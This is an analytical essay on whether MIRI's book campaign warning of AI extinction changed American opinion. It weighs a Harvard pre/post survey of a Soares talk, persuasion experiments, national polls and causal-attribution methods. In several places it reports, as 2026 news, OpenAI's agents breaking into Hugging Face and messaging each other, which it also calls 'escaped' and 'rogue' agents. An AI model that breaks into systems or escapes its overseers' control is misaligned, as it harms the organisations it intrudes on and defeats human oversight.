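Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then talked with him for about 35 minutes, raising objections that Kestin had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that today's language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. They were told to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, so their answers are not forecasts of what will happen.

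Respondents chose one of seven bins: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares replaced each answer with its bin's midpoint, so 40–60% became 50%.

The mean rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The median answer moved from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, which the paper summarises as a rise from 50% to 70%. That is about three times the rise in the mean, but the median moves by a whole bin as soon as the middle respondent crosses a boundary. If that respondent went from 59% to 61%, the median would rise by 20 points, but it would miss a change from 41% to 59%.

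Most people (61%) stayed in the same bin, while 33% moved up and 7% moved down. The results differed a lot depending on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same bin | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
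| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All 89 | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one attendee who had heard nothing about the subject before, and the totals imply that this person moved up too.

This is encouraging for MIRI, since a public campaign is mostly meant for newcomers. But only nine near-newcomers moved up, and the apparent reversal among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so listeners who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand. If several did, some of the most impressed listeners would have ended up in the top row, exaggerating the pattern.

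Among the 89 people, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people. Agreement had little room to rise, so the change is clearer in the share who strongly agreed, which rose from 73% to 85%.

### Weaknesses in the design

Of the 35 people who changed bins, 29 moved up. If moves in either direction had been equally likely, a split at least this favourable to Soares would occur about once in 17,000 such events. Chance is therefore a less serious concern than who attended and why they might have changed their answers.

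The audience was far from typical. Its mean estimate was above 50% before Soares spoke, whereas the Americans in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gave a mean of 24% and a median of 11% on a similar question. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may also have differed from those who answered both. Some may have left early because the talk wasn't convincing them. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the mean rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 among those who answered both.

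People answered the same questions again about an hour later, when many would have remembered their first answers. They had just listened to a polite, well-prepared speaker and could easily guess which way he hoped they would move. The survey's anonymity would have reduced the pressure to please him, but not removed it. But the wide bins make it harder for politeness alone to produce the result, because someone who added five points out of courtesy would usually stay in the same bin.

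The paper acknowledges the self-selection, the missing answers, the social pressure and the small number of experts, and that results from one event with one speaker may not apply elsewhere. Its limitations section doesn't mention that there was no control group, that nobody asked the audience again weeks later, or that the speaker was one of the two authors. Soares's employer is disclosed under the title, but as president of MIRI he had a stake in the result, and an independent team would have made it more credible.

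A control group would have helped most. If 89 people at an unrelated Harvard lecture had answered the same questions twice, an hour apart, their answers would have shown how much people's estimates change when they haven't heard Soares. This wouldn't have measured the effect of politeness, though, because people at the other lecture would have had no reason to please him.

### A national poll from 2023 is no baseline

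Kestin and Soares took the wording of their question on global priority from the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 American voters that July for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the populations differ, but say the gap between 70% and the 96% at Harvard is consistent with people giving AI risk a higher priority as the technology has advanced.

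This result is also consistent with no change in public opinion, since agreement in an audience of this kind might well have been above 90% in 2023. The paper cites a third result, from 2024, when about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. If the three figures were a trend, concern would have nearly halved in a year and then more than doubled.

Even two national samples can give different results for the same statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Agreement was 11 points lower than in YouGov's survey.

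### Experiments with a control group

Nobody seems to have published a randomized experiment that used the book's text or the authors' interviews, let alone one that surveyed participants again weeks later. The closest studies tested other material about the same danger.

The largest study is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments in 2024, they assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines and opening lines about extinction, present-day harms or AI's benefits, or to read no headlines. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, and it was no longer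 statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

So extinction messages can change minds a little, even among people who did not choose to read about the subject. But a few headlines provide much less exposure to the argument than a book. The experiments also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to political action, but the main text of the article doesn't report the results.

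Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* covers longer texts and, unlike the Harvard survey, includes a follow-up. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them one of four essays on AI risk or an essay on a different subject. Average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people who read any of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned than the comparison group. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

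This is the best evidence that a written argument about AI risk has a lasting effect, but it has weaknesses. About 3,600 people answered the first survey and only about 2,300 came back, and those who did may have been more interested. All the participants read a blog that had discussed AI risk for years. One of them objected that participants could tell which essays were meant to persuade them and might have gone along with an author they liked. Alexander had foreseen part of this problem and asked half the sample no questions beforehand, so they had no earlier answer to revise upwards. Their results were similar, but goodwill towards him could still have affected them.

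If the same share of the Harvard effect lasted a month, a bit over four of the 6.4 points would remain. The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. At that rate, about three points would remain.

Brief arguments had much less effect in a study by AI Impacts, which polled about 570 Americans over four rounds. In the main round, 500 people each estimated the probability of catastrophe, saw one argument and estimated it again. The second estimate was higher for 20% of them, lower for 15% and unchanged for 65%. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

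The study also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Some participants may have barely read the arguments. In an early round, when each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and mostly moved the other way, but Soares was on stage to answer them.

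An experiment on the book itself would be cheap compared with measuring national opinion. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups whose answers have a standard deviation of *s*, a researcher needs about

*n* = 16 × *s*² / *d*²

people in each. If estimates of extinction risk have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, detecting a lasting effect of 3.2 points takes about 1,400 people per group. One group would read a chapter of the book and the other a chapter of something else, and a month later both would answer a survey that didn't mention either.

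### Yudkowsky's own words, and three minutes with an explainer

The closest anyone has come to testing a MIRI author's writing was an April 2023 study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks. The group showed each of several news articles and videos to 50 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Its paper *AI X-risk in the News* reports that Yudkowsky's TIME article raised the mean estimate of the risk of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item. A different TIME article on the same danger raised it by about four points.

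The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that support for a six-month pause by AI labs also rose, with the share answering "yes" going from 24% to 39%, averaged over the items. After reading Yudkowsky's article, people rated their likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale. The article calls for shutting advanced AI down, much as the book does, so this result suggests that bluntness doesn't put most readers off.

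The study had 50 readers per item and no control group, so its exact figures and ranking don't deserve much weight. One reader of the study added that unweighted Prolific samples lean well to the left, and that 74% of participants there had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory says it measured only short-term effects.

A smaller pilot, Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, produced more dramatic results. Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four short texts on AI risk. One compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the survey, including the reading. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public views of AI risk are "highly tractable" (easy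 to influence).

Wilson's pilot can't show that the text made people more concerned. He didn't ask how concerned they were before they read it. He asked whether the text had changed their concern, and offered one answer for "less", one for "no change" and three for different degrees of "more", so a person choosing at random would have reported greater concern 60% of the time. The pilot also had no comparison group that didn't read the text, and it didn't survey participants again later.

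Twenty of the 100 were also friends and relatives who, by Wilson's account, had heard months of talk about AI risk. They don't account for the result, because even if all 20 said they were more concerned, so did about 74% of the paid strangers. The form of the question is a more likely explanation, since AI Impacts asked for a number before and after, and only 20% of its respondents raised theirs.

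Wilson calls the effect moderate based on Cohen's *f*, a statistic that in his analysis measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading any of them changed people's minds. Those differences could easily have been due to chance. He called the study a pilot and hoped to run larger ones, but later said he had moved on to teaching workshops.

### Belief without mobilization

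Even if the argument persuades people, it may not get them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published two months after the launch, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization and probably won't. They use the book's title as an example of a message so stark that most people will notice it and then dismiss it.

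Part of their case comes from general psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. For direct evidence about AI, they point to searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low despite years of public warnings. They also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

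They then tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, about a month after the launch. People repeatedly saw four messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

This method measures which messages people prefer, so one message has to rank last even if they all work. Participants said which messages would make them more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but the test did not record whether anyone did either. Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a poor line about extinction could have done the same to its theme. The winning themes did not clearly lead to action either.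 In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

The claim about mobilization is still plausible, and it fits the finding that most voters who expect extinction don't rank AI among their top issues. Trippenbach and colleagues' psychological explanation, that much of the population may be unable to engage with the message at all, is less secure. If it were right, extinction headlines probably wouldn't have raised concern among the thousands of ordinary participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Awareness has also grown over the longer run. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in the latest of four surveys.

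The Harvard result is compatible with what Trippenbach and colleagues write about action, because it concerns stated belief. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether anyone planned to write to Congress or give money. Like Dana, the imaginary voter, a listener could become more worried without acting differently.

Focus groups from the following summer suggest that extinction messages can work better with a concrete example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds in which participants reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. By August the researchers had replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified,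 and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

There was no control group here either, and the second script differed in other ways. For instance, it included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. But people in the first round supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so persuading people about extinction may not have been necessary, at least for those policies.

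### Hearing the argument and accepting it

In all these studies, people had a reason to pay attention to the argument. Prolific participants were paid to read it, Alexander's readers had volunteered, and the Harvard audience had come to a Wednesday evening event. The results make it likely that warnings about superintelligence persuade some of the people who attend to them, usually by a small amount, and that part of the effect lasts for at least a few weeks.

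None of this shows how many Americans heard the argument. The survey would have produced the same figures if only the people in that hall had bought the book. Nor can those figures simply be multiplied by the audience for the campaign's videos. Unlike the people in the hall, someone who saw the viral TikTok clip of Soares at Harvard had not chosen to spend an hour on the subject, and may not have watched the whole clip.

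## Separating MIRI's effect from everything else that happened

Quinnipiac found that pessimism about AI in daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Neither chance nor the book's own readers and viewers can explain a rise that large. Most of it probably came from the many other things happening at the time.

### Other events that could have changed people's minds

Some of the competing events were campaigns much like MIRI's. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, according to a news item shown beside its press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips got advice on how to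 warn their followers about rogue AI. Those followers would have heard something close to MIRI's message from people who don't work for MIRI.

Other events had little to do with extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a moratorium on data centres in March 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) links the public's growing worries to companies' spending on AI, including $650 billion from four of them.

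| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Throughout | Predictions that AI will replace workers |
| 3 April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within about three years |
| *May 2025* | *MIRI announces the book* |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| *16 September 2025* | *The launch* |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs a law on AI companies' safety protocols |
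| 22 October 2025 | FLI publishes the Statement on Superintelligence |
| December 2025 | TIME names the "Architects of AI" Person of the Year |
| 9 February 2026 | FLI begins its national campaign for AI regulation |
| 25 March 2026 | Sanders announces the data-centre bill |
| April 2026 | Other groups recruit video makers to warn about rogue AI |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
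| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases its model Astra; Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| Mid-September 2026 | AI companies call for a slowdown |
| Late September 2026 | Six AI developers agree to voluntary safety principles with President Trump |

YouGov asked about human extinction in June 2025 and again at the start of April 2026. The launch and six other dated events fell between the two polls.

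### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* 36 days after the book's launch, on almost the same subject. The statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. That makes it a conditional pause, although many people called it a ban, as Bloomberg Law did in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

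AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Richard Branson and Prince Harry. Members of the public could also sign, and a later count was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Even if all of them were American, they would be less than 0.03% of the country's adults. The news coverage probably mattered much more. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS and the Washington Post.

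Several people supported both the Statement and the book. Steve Bannon and the musician Grimes signed the Statement, and MIRI (2025) names both among the book's admirers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, wrote a blurb for the book and was one of the Statement's leading signatories. Soares also backed the Statement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a blog post, reports that he would have worded it differently but did not want to quarrel over small differences. The post opens by offering the book's title as another way to describe the danger.

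None of this shows that the book produced the Statement. FLI had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, which Bengio also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* places the Statement in a line of open letters that includes the Center's own, from May 2023. FLI also promoted the Statement with a poll whose interviews began on 29 September, so it was probably planning the Statement by then, less than two weeks after the book came out. The book may have made some people more willing to sign, but it's at least as likely that MIRI and FLI both drew support from the same group of prominent people who were already worried.

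### Looking for a jump at the launch

The standard way to estimate the effect of a dated event on something measured repeatedly is an interrupted time series. The researcher fits a line to the readings before the event, extends it, and checks whether the later readings depart from it:

*Y*ₜ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*L*ₜ + *b*₃(*t* − *T*)*L*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *Y*ₜ is the share of people who are concerned in month *t*, and *T* is the month of the launch. *L*ₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, so the terms containing it only come into play afterwards. The other letters are:

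- *b*₀, the level at the start of the series
- *b*₁, the trend before the launch, in points a month
- *b*₂, the sudden jump at the launch
- *b*₃, the change in the monthly trend after it
- *e*ₜ, the error, which covers sampling chance and anything else that the line misses

In an invented example, concern is at 40% in January 2025 and rises by half a point a month, so it would reach 47% in March 2026 without the campaign. At the launch in mid-September, it jumps by two points, then rises by 0.7 points a month and reaches about 50% by March 2026. Concern has risen nearly six points since the launch, but the estimated effect is only about three points, because the old trend would have produced the rest.

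This calculation needs a good many readings on both sides. YouGov's question on human extinction has three in the months before the launch (36%, 37% and 43%) and one in the spring after it (45%). With a single later reading, nobody can tell a jump from a change of trend. Worse, the answer depends almost entirely on how the analyst extends the earlier readings:

- If concern would have stayed at its June 2025 level, the launch and everything after it added two points.
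- A straight line through all three readings would have reached about 51% by spring 2026, which makes the effect a fall of six points.
- A line through only the last two would have reached nearly 60%, for a fall of about 14.

The last of these is absurd, since hardly anybody thinks the book reduced public concern by 14 points. But the formula gives no way to rule it out. It assumes that the old trend would have continued, and three readings are far too few to show whether there was a trend at all.

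### The 36 days between the launch and the Statement

Even with a longer series, an analyst would have to account for the Statement. One way is to add another term, *b*₄*S*ₜ, where *S*ₜ is 0 until 22 October 2025 and 1 afterwards. *L* and *S* are then both 0 before 16 September and both 1 after 22 October, so they differ only in the 36 days between. If no pollster repeated the question in those days, the data determine only the sum of the two jumps, not the size of each.

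Suppose a pollster finds 43% on 1 September and 47% on 1 December, with no earlier trend. The book could have added four points and the Statement none, or the reverse. Or the book could have added six while the Statement's celebrities put people off and subtracted two. All three would produce the same poll results. A larger sample would measure the change more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the book's effect from the Statement's.

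More frequent polling would help separate the book's effect from the Statement's. Five weekly polls of 1,000 people would fit into the 36 days between them. Pooled and compared with the five weeks before the launch, they would have a margin of error of about two points on the change, and an 80% chance of detecting a jump of 2.8 points. That is much better than any polling that exists for the autumn of 2025, but still too coarse for the 1.5 points estimated under the most generous assumptions about the authors' audience. The polls would also catch only an immediate effect. If somebody bought the book in September and changed their mind when they finished it in November, the change would be attributed to the Statement.

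### A monthly question that began in March 2026

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos ask one question about AI every month, and it's a good example of how a regular series can mislead. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of adults in September 2026 thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question began.

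But the question began in March 2026, six months after the launch. "The highest since March" therefore compares September 2026 only with months when the book was already out, and the series has no earlier baseline for judging the campaign's effect.

The three-point rise is also small. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about as large, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points. Even if the rise was real, other events could also explain it. Astra's release, the Sanders–Casar bill, Coxon's resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown all came in the three weeks before the September poll closed. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had followed the news about the slowdown calls, a far larger share than any plausible estimate of the book's audience.

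### Comparing places that heard more with places that heard less

National events reach everyone, more or less. So another way to isolate a campaign is to look for places or people it reached unevenly and compare how far each moved:

effect = (change where the campaign reached more people) − (change where it reached fewer)

If concern rose from 50% to 56% in towns that the authors visited and from 48% to 52% in similar towns that they didn't, the estimated effect of the visits is two percentage points. The Statement, the hacking agents and the price of electricity would have affected both groups of towns, and their effects cancel out if they were equal in both.

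Ion Bogdan Vasi and colleagues (2015), in *"No Fracking Way!"*, used this kind of comparison to study *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary against fracking (the extraction of gas by fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid). They found that the film increased web searches, social media posts and newspaper articles about fracking. They also examined where people had held local screenings in the states above the Marcellus Shale, a large gas deposit under Pennsylvania and its neighbours. The screenings contributed to local protest against fracking, which in turn made local governments more likely to pass moratoria.

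This is about the best precedent MIRI could hope for, a work with an alarming message that led, through local organising, to bans. The study has a weakness that a study of the book would share. People don't put on screenings at random, and activists may have chosen towns where opposition was already growing. Statistical controls can adjust only for the differences that researchers measured.

To study the book this way, exposure to it would first have to vary from place to place. Gas wells and screenings are in particular locations, whereas most of MIRI's campaign went out on podcasts and video channels available nationwide. Some exposure did vary locally, through talks, bookshop sales and library loans, and a publisher or a library system could supply figures for the last two. The numbers would presumably be highest in Berkeley and Boston, which differ from the rest of America in other ways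 that affect opinions about AI.

The second requirement is a large number of local interviews. Comparing two groups of places at two dates combines the sampling error of four polls. A margin of error of two points on the effect would require about 9,600 people in each poll, or more than 38,000 interviews in total. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people includes about 20 per state on average.

Another approach is to compare individuals instead of places. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports interviews with 4,446 adults from 13 to 18 August 2025, a month before the launch. They belong to a standing panel, so Ipsos could in principle re-interview many of them, ask who had since read the book or heard its authors, and see whether those people's views changed more than the others' did. But if the campaign reached 1% of adults, the sample would include only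 about 44 of the people it reached, and the margin of error on their answers alone would be around 15 points. Those people would also have chosen to read or listen, so they may have already differed from the rest of the sample.

### Choosing the date by chance

Randomizing when articles appear removes the problem of self-selection. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White got 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part in an experiment. A few outlets at a time agreed to run articles on a subject such as immigration. The researchers picked two suitable weeks and randomly chose one for the articles. They then compared how much Americans posted about the subject on Twitter in the two weeks.

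In the week they were published, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, about 63% of a normal day's volume. Spread over seven days, that is roughly 9% more than usual. Other news was just as likely to fall in the comparison week as in the publication week, so across many repetitions it can't explain the difference.

Nobody could have randomised the timing of the book itself, because it had one publication date, which everyone knew months ahead. But much of a campaign is easier to schedule. An organisation with ten opinion pieces ready, or ten video makers willing to post, can randomly assign each one a week. MIRI's cinema advertisement of late 2026 would have been an even better opportunity, since somebody has to decide which towns see it first and could choose them at random at no extra cost.

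A result like King, Schneer and White's would still only show how much people talk. A researcher can detect a 9% increase in posts about superintelligence with an automated count, but would need a survey to find out whether anybody had changed their mind.

### Did fear of extinction rise more than fear for jobs?

A cheaper test uses polls already taken. If a particular cause shifted opinion, answers to the questions most closely related to it should change most. For example, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months of 2026, while views of AI overall held steady. This suggests that something about data centres was responsible, rather than a general turn against AI.

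If MIRI's campaign drove the public's growing pessimism, concern about extinction should have risen more than concern about work or schools, but in the repeated polls it didn't. Concern about extinction rose by only two points in YouGov's polls, while the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their own industry rose by ten. The large increases in Quinnipiac's polls were in concern about jobs, education and daily life.

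In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October 2026, 62% of registered voters agreed that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes this as roughly the same share as in August 2025. So opinion on a question close to the book's subject seems to have been about the same four weeks before the launch and a year after it, with the Statement, the escaped agents and Coxon in between.

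GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* gives the August 2025 result as 58%, a figure that covers all adults instead of voters. Comparing it with October's 62% would show a four-point rise caused by the change in who was counted. The jobs figures aren't directly comparable either. In August 2025, 71% of adults were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and in October 2026, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Because those are different questions, the Reuters/Ipsos polls can't show whether fear for jobs grew faster than fear of extinction.

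The available polls therefore suggest that MIRI's message wasn't what soured Americans on AI in general. But they don't rule out a modest effect on beliefs about extinction, because the margin of error on YouGov's change is 5.5 points and Reuters describes its comparison only as "roughly the same".

The test also has faults that more data wouldn't fix. A big rise in fear of extinction wouldn't have singled out MIRI as the cause, because the Statement and Coxon's warning would have caused one too. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about its other effects, so a wave of layoffs might raise concern about extinction even if the book had no effect. If a summer of news about rogue agents didn't shift the Reuters/Ipsos figure, perhaps very little would. The word "could" also makes the poll statement easy to agree with, so a voter who has become much more worried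 may give the same answer both times.

### Causes that depend on each other

Even if researchers knew exactly what opinion would have been under every combination of events, they might still be unable to say what share of a change was due to MIRI. The figures in this invented example are support for a ban at the end of 2025.

| | Without the book | With the book |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Statement | 50% | 51% |
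| With the Statement | 52% | 56% |

Support rose by six points in all, from 50% to 56%. Without the book it would have been 52%, so the book made a difference of four points. Without the Statement it would have been 51%, so the Statement made a difference of five. The two differences add up to more than six because the book and the Statement worked better together than separately, perhaps because people who knew the argument found the signatures more convincing. That extra effect needs both, so it is counted in each difference.

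Economists have a rule for such cases, the Shapley value, which averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could have come. The book adds one point if it comes first and four if it comes second, so it gets 2.5. The Statement gets 3.5. These shares sum to six, but the rule is a convention for dividing a total fairly and doesn't reveal any further fact about who caused what.

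Conversely, if either the book or the Statement alone would have persuaded the same people, removing one changes nothing, so both seem to have had no effect. And if FLI would never have published the Statement without the book, removing the book removes both, and the book gets credit for all six points. The Statement is then part of how the book worked rather than a confounder, and controlling for it would subtract an effect that MIRI caused.

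The events of summer 2026 raise the same difficulty. MIRI had nothing to do with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. But someone who had read in the book that companies grow AI systems without understanding them might have seen the break-in as a warning rather than an ordinary computer crime. The book's effect would then not have been measurable until July 2026, when it would have looked like an effect of the news.

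In each of these cases, the question of what opinion would have been without the campaign has a single answer, even if nobody can find it out. But claims about credit are usually about how much of the rise was due to MIRI, and that question may not have a single answer.

### How much of this would have happened anyway?

The case for an indirect effect relies on a few influential people. MIRI wrote in December 2025 that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive than a year earlier, but that it remained to be seen how much would turn into action. Bannon interviewed Soares at the launch and signed the Statement five weeks later. A year after that, Reuters named him and Sanders as the prominent figures who wanted federal action on AI.

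The Sanders–Casar bill also looks a lot like what MIRI wants. It would ban superintelligence, punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and direct the United States to seek international agreements to stop anyone from building it anywhere. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In 2024, when MIRI said that only a worldwide shutdown would be enough, hardly anyone in Washington would have endorsed one.

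But the reasons Sanders gives come from sources other than MIRI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another ("We've found other agents!") and promises that AI companies made and, in the sponsors' view, broke. It mentions neither MIRI nor the book. At an earlier panel, Sanders cited the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. This is weak evidence against MIRI's influence. Even a politician who had learned everything from Yudkowsky would be wise to quote the companies, since voters can't dismiss OpenAI's own admissions as an outsider's fears.

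The case that opinion would have moved anyway seems stronger for the public than for politicians. In May 2023, 61% of Americans already believed that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The idea is also much older. When the Associated Press asked a Minnesota truck driver about AI in October 2026, he talked first about self-driving trucks taking his job and then about *Terminator*, a film from 1984 (the Los Angeles Times carried the interview). He could have got the idea from the film without ever hearing of Yudkowsky.

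People were also using AI more. Balara reports that the share of voters who used it at least monthly rose by six points in the second half of 2025, to 48%. Over the two years to December 2025, the share who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by seven points, to 63%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* links the recent negative turn in Gallup's figures to AI's arrival in businesses and classrooms. That would explain why opinion worsened most on jobs and education, which a book about extinction does not explain.

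The warnings that drew the most attention in 2026 came from inside the companies. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) quotes him urging other researchers to "call for different conditions". His post might have caused the same alarm without the book. Or more people might have dismissed it if fewer journalists had spent the previous year getting used to the idea that serious people believe such warnings. MIRI says the danger became known in the policy world only recently, after more than two decades of its own warnings, and that is consistent with either possibility.

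Some of this could still be checked by asking the Statement's first 700 signatories whether they had read the book before they signed, and whether they would have signed without it. Nobody seems to have done so. Their memories would be imperfect, and some would give a fellow campaigner too much credit, but if almost none had opened the book by October 2025, that would rule out the most obvious way it could have influenced the Statement.
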